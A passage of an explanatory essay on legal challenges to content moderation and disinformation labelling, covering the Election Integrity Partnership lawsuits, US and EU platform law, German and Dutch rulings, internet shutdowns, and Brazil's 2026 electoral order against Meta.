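A user therefore has to prove that an official drew attention to her post and did so with some kind of threat. Neither depends on whether the official was right about the post. Suppose an emergency manager in the flooded valley honestly mistakes the dam rumour for a foreign operation and sends the platform a list of 200 residents. If the platform suspends all 200 without being threatened, they can probably show that the manager's list caused the suspensions, but they would still lose under O'Handley.

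### The Election Integrity Partnership

The longest-running American dispute of this kind concerns researchers who monitored rumours before the 2020 election. The Stanford Internet Observatory, Kate Starbird's centre at the University of Washington, Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab formed the Election Integrity Partnership in July 2020. They expected foreign operators to try to discredit the vote. DiResta (2026) writes in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* that most of the stories they found came instead from the sitting president and his circle. DiResta helped lead the project, so she is defending her own work.

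The researchers, most of them Stanford undergraduates, opened a "ticket" for each rumour and recorded how it spread. Trusted outsiders could also send in reports (Poynter, 2022). These outsiders included CISA and the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office for countering foreign propaganda. If a post seemed to break a platform's rules, the researchers sometimes told the platform.

#### The accusers' case

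Critics say the project allowed the government to do indirectly what it could not lawfully do itself. In May 2023 the conservative group America First Legal sued on behalf of Hines and Jim Hoft, who owns the website The Gateway Pundit. Their complaint called the project "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history". The suit also covered the Virality Project, a later study of rumours about vaccines. According to FindLaw's *Hines v. Stamos*, the claims included a civil rights conspiracy, a First Amendment violation and interference with business.

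The government and the project were in contact, as alleged. The Washington Examiner's *DHS recommended State Department contact 2020 election ‘censorship’ group* describes emails between officials and the researchers from October 2020. A House committee published a critical report in November 2023. On August 21, 2026, Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, released more documents and said that the partnership had "functioned as a government censorship-by-proxy operation".

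Her main example was a ticket from an analyst at the Global Engagement Center about leaked video calls among left-wing activists, which many people online took as evidence of a planned coup. The analyst reported being unable to look into the posts further "due to potential nexuses with U.S. persons", but thought foreign media might amplify them. This is the critics' best evidence, because a government office that could not investigate Americans passed a domestic story to a group that could. People can reasonably object to that even if nobody asked for the posts to be removed.

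#### The researchers' reply

DiResta answers that the centre's part was small and mostly about foreign propaganda. It submitted 15 tickets, compared with the 639 that the project judged to be within its scope. Thirteen named a foreign state outlet or proxy, and the researchers raised only nine with platforms. The same analyst reported three days later that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was amplifying the story about the calls. DiResta adds that in none of the 15 tickets did the centre ask for anyone to be censored.

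Rogers also cited 475,581 tweets about the calls. DiResta explains that the researchers counted those tweets after the election to measure how far the story had spread. The researchers did not send the tweets to Twitter, and the total is evidence that the story went viral.

Platforms took no detectable action on 65 per cent of the links the partnership reported. They labelled 21 per cent, removed 13 per cent and put 1 per cent behind a warning. The House committee itself published the tickets, so readers can check these figures without relying on DiResta. The figures refute the claim of mass censorship, but they don't show whether every report was justified. DiResta says the removals were mostly of obvious violations, such as phishing and fake official accounts. Nobody has published a check of whether the labelled posts deserved their labels.

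#### The rulings

In December 2024, Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to collect evidence about the defendants' links to Louisiana. The documents did not prove the "active steps to censor citizens in Louisiana" that America First Legal had predicted in a press release, and Doughty dismissed the case on July 1, 2026. DiResta (2026) writes in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that Hines's content appeared in one ticket in the history of both projects, and that an analyst had marked that ticket as out of scope.

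Nineteen tickets contained material from The Gateway Pundit, and the researchers reported some of it to platforms. In one case, Facebook had labelled the post hours before they reported it. Doughty contrasted Hines's situation with O'Handley's in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026): "Here, no one placed anything on Facebook's radar."

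Hines appealed, but Hoft did not, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 24, 2026. The extracts in Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026) show that her argument rested on timing. On September 8, 2020, the Democratic National Committee sent the partnership more than 200 web pages and posts, including one by Hines. The next day Facebook removed a different post of hers, which linked to an article called *Masks Don't Work*. The judges held that the one-day gap could not show that the Democrats' list caused the removal. No document showed the researchers mentioning Hines to Facebook, and Facebook never acted against the post on the list.

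Hines said that undiscovered messages might prove her case, but she had not asked the district court for them. The opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't set a precedent.

Facebook told Hines that it had reduced the distribution of her page partly for repeated "Inauthentic Behavior", although she was a real person running a real campaign. The label may have had a basis, since the judges noted that she had deliberately tried to get around Facebook's moderation. No court decided whether the label was accurate or whether a milder response would have been enough, because Hines sued the researchers rather than Facebook and did not dispute that the restrictions fitted Facebook's policies.

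The litigation also made it harder to find real operations. Stanford spent millions of dollars on its defence and closed the Internet Observatory, which had published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, according to DiResta. The State Department closed the Global Engagement Center's successor in April 2025.

In 2023, both Judge Doughty and the Fifth Circuit accepted much of the case against federal officials, so DiResta (2026) goes too far in claiming, in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, that the theory of a censorship conspiracy has "lost in every court that has examined the evidence". The Fifth Circuit did, however, drop the State Department and the Stanford observatory from its order.

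### Suing the platform in the United States

An American user who sues the platform itself faces different obstacles. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so the Ninth Circuit also rejected O'Handley's constitutional claims against Twitter. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from lawsuits over their decisions to remove users' posts. The terms of service may also require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In Hines v. Stamos, neither side disputed that Facebook's and Twitter's terms contained arbitration clauses.

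Texas and Florida tried to change this balance with laws that limited what large platforms could remove. The Texas law barred platforms from removing posts because of a user's viewpoint. It also required them to explain removals and hear appeals, which is closer to what a wrongly flagged person needs. Trade groups for the platforms challenged both laws, and the Supreme Court decided the cases together in Moody v. NetChoice in July 2024. It set aside both appeals court rulings because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

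The majority still gave the lower courts strong guidance. When a platform chooses which posts to include in a feed such as Facebook's, it exercises editorial judgment. The First Amendment protects that judgment, so a state cannot override it to produce a mix of opinions it prefers. The challenge to the Texas law was still pending in the Fifth Circuit in June 2026, according to Techdirt's *5th circuit* page.

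Moody may allow some claims about automated errors. In a separate opinion, Barrett asked whether First Amendment protection would still apply if a platform's owners handed removal decisions to an AI tool. The argument for protection assumes that a removal expresses the platform's view. A company that suspends flood victims because its software mistook them for a foreign network has not expressed a view about them, and would probably say that it never meant to suspend them. No court has yet granted a remedy on this basis. For now, American platforms are free to decide whether to apply a proportionality test.

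### Suing the platform in Europe

European law gives the same user enforceable rights. The EU's Digital Services Act contains several duties that bear on a wrong judgment about a campaign:

- Under Article 14, a platform must be diligent, objective and proportionate when it enforces its terms, and must pay due regard to users' fundamental rights.
- Under Article 17, it must give clear and specific reasons when it removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account. The reasons must include the facts it relied on and whether it used automated means.
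- Under Article 20, it must let users complain, and it may not decide those complaints by automated means alone.

Article 14 thus turns proportionality from a policy that platforms may adopt into a legal duty.

The duty to give reasons has an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so that platforms need not write to every spammer. A platform that mistakes thousands of residents for spammers might therefore send them nothing. That would be wrong, because the exception depends on what the content is, not on how the software classified it.

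Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, won two cases of this kind against X in July 2024. In October 2023 he discovered that other users could hardly find his account. X's software had apparently mistaken a post criticising the European Commission's proposed law against child sexual abuse material for the material itself. A text classifier made this mistake, not a coordination detector, but his position was similar to that of a flood victim whose posts are hidden without notice.

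In one Amsterdam judgment, the court applied contract law and the Digital Services Act. It held that X could not reserve the right to restrict a paying user's access whenever it liked, and that X had not properly explained the restriction or given him an adequate way to contact it. In the other, the court held under European data protection law that the restriction was an automated decision that significantly affected him, since he used the account for his work. It ordered X to explain how it had made the decision.

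Neither judgment addressed whether a lighter measure would have been enough. The order to explain may still be the more useful remedy for someone wrongly accused of coordination, who cannot otherwise see the evidence against them.

German courts have looked more closely at the substance of such disputes. In July 2021, the Federal Court of Justice decided two cases about users whose posts on migrants Facebook had deleted as hate speech in 2018. Facebook had also temporarily suspended their accounts. The court weighed the users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business. It accepted that Facebook could forbid some lawful speech, as long as it had objective reasons and did not act arbitrarily.

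Facebook's terms failed this test because they did not guarantee a fair procedure. Facebook had to promise to inform users about a deleted post, at least afterwards. Before suspending an account, it had to tell the user why, let them respond, and then make a new decision. The court allowed narrow exceptions to the advance hearing. Because the terms were invalid, Facebook had to restore the posts.

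This order suits cases where people share false information by mistake. A platform can delete a false flood warning first and discuss it later, but it normally has to hear from a resident before it suspends her account. A platform that believes it has found thirty people running a hostile campaign will argue that advance notice gives them time to destroy evidence or open new accounts. That may justify an exception, but the argument is much weaker for thousands of accounts that software has flagged and nobody has checked.

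The German rulings came three years after the deletions, but courts can act much faster when there is a deadline. In May 2019, four days before the European election in Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore the page of a small far-right party. Because the order was interim, the court compared the harm each outcome would do if it proved wrong, and did not decide whether Facebook had been right to block the page.

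### Challenging the label itself

An official body can do considerable harm to a person or newspaper by listing them as spreaders of hostile disinformation, even if none of their posts are removed. The main European court challenge to such a listing ended without a judgment.

EUvsDisinfo is a website that a team in the EU's diplomatic service runs to expose pro-Kremlin disinformation. Its database included items from three Dutch outlets: the blogs GeenStijl and The Post Online and the regional newspaper De Gelderlander. In early 2018 the three began proceedings in the Netherlands and demanded corrections. The EU team removed the items and the outlets dropped the case. The Dutch parliament had meanwhile passed a motion calling for the site's closure, but the EU kept it running.

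The outlets got the entries removed within weeks, which was a nearly complete success for them. But no judge ruled on what evidence an official body needs before it publishes such an entry, or whether it must ask the publisher first, so the next person has no ruling to rely on. The database recorded that a claim favourable to the Kremlin had appeared in an article, which is little evidence of who controls the outlet. Hamilton 68 encouraged the same confusion between people who spread a state's themes and people who work for it.

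An American case over labels ended the same way. The Daily Wire and The Federalist, two conservative news sites, joined Texas in suing the State Department. They objected that its Global Engagement Center had funded or promoted NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, two companies that separately rated the sites as unreliable. The weak point, DiResta explains, was that the money supported the companies' work on foreign propaganda, and NewsGuard declared that none of it paid for its ratings of American media. The sites argued that the promotion was enough to make the government responsible.

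The suit survived an early attempt to dismiss it, but the Trump administration settled in April 2026, before any court had ruled on that argument. The settlement, which lasts until January 31, 2036, bars the department from funding or recommending tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' lawful speech. The department may still use tools against foreign threats and tools that check whether content comes from a foreign government. This distinction is sensible in principle, but it depends on someone having already attributed the content correctly.

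### Emergency measures

Governments sometimes respond to the fear of hostile messages with measures that affect everyone. India's Supreme Court considered one of the most severe of these measures in Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India (January 2020). The government had cut off internet access in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, when it ended the region's special constitutional status, saying this was needed to prevent terrorism and incitement. Bhasin, the editor of a local newspaper, could not publish normally.

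The court held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet. A shutdown must therefore be necessary and proportionate, and the authorities must consider whether a milder measure would work. They must publish their orders so people can challenge them, and they may not suspend the internet indefinitely. The court also required a committee to review each order regularly.

The judgment gives one of the fullest accounts of the principles of proportionality in these cases, but the court did not apply its test to the shutdown before it. It told the government to review its own orders and withdraw any that failed the test. Slow mobile internet returned later that month, and fast mobile internet only in February 2021, a year and a half after the shutdown began.

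The EU's General Court applied the full proportionality test in July 2022, when it rejected RT France's challenge to the ban the EU had imposed on its broadcasts after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The judges noted that the ban was temporary and reversible and that the Russian state controlled the channel. They also found that a warning banner would not have been enough. The reasoning is hard to apply to a crisis rumour, because it was already clear who was behind RT.

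Romania's Constitutional Court acted on a far less certain attribution in December 2024. It annulled the first round of the presidential election two days before the runoff, after officials released intelligence documents about a TikTok campaign that had helped a pro-Russian candidate. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that a domestic party had paid for one of the campaigns that ended up benefiting him. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises European states, warned the following month that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

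On October 15, 2026, ten days before Brazil's presidential runoff, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of using biased algorithms and AI restrictions to favour his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. An electoral court judge ordered Meta the same day to treat the candidates equally (Associated Press, *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta*, 2026). By the next evening, a majority of the court had backed the order (Morales, *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta*, 2026).

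Meta denied any political bias. On October 19, Lula's campaign complained that Meta was ignoring the order (Fonseca, 2026, *Lula Campaign Says Meta Defies Court Order*). A day later, Meta said it had complied and blamed technical limitations for its recent errors (Savarese, 2026, *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*). Its measures included the two-hour human review for the campaigns' advertising accounts, which Meta presented as its own system. However, EconoTimes (2026), in *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review*, describes the review as court-ordered.

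This was much faster than the six years Hines waited for a final answer about a post from 2020. Judges could apply the order's standard within a day because they did not need to find out how Meta's software worked or how many of its decisions were wrong. But equal treatment is a different standard from proportionality, since Meta could meet it by wrongly blocking both campaigns equally often.

Two further actions were closer to the situation of ordinary users. On October 21, four days before the vote, federal prosecutors sued Meta to stop arbitrary bans and cuts in reach on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp (Morales (2026), in *Brazil Prosecutors Sue Meta Over Bans*). The newspaper Estadão asked the electoral court to intervene, saying Meta had deleted 31 of its election posts on Instagram (Morales (2026), in *Brazil Newspaper Asks Court to Stop Meta*). To decide whether a ban is arbitrary,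 a court has to look at the reasons for it, which the order on equal treatment did not require.
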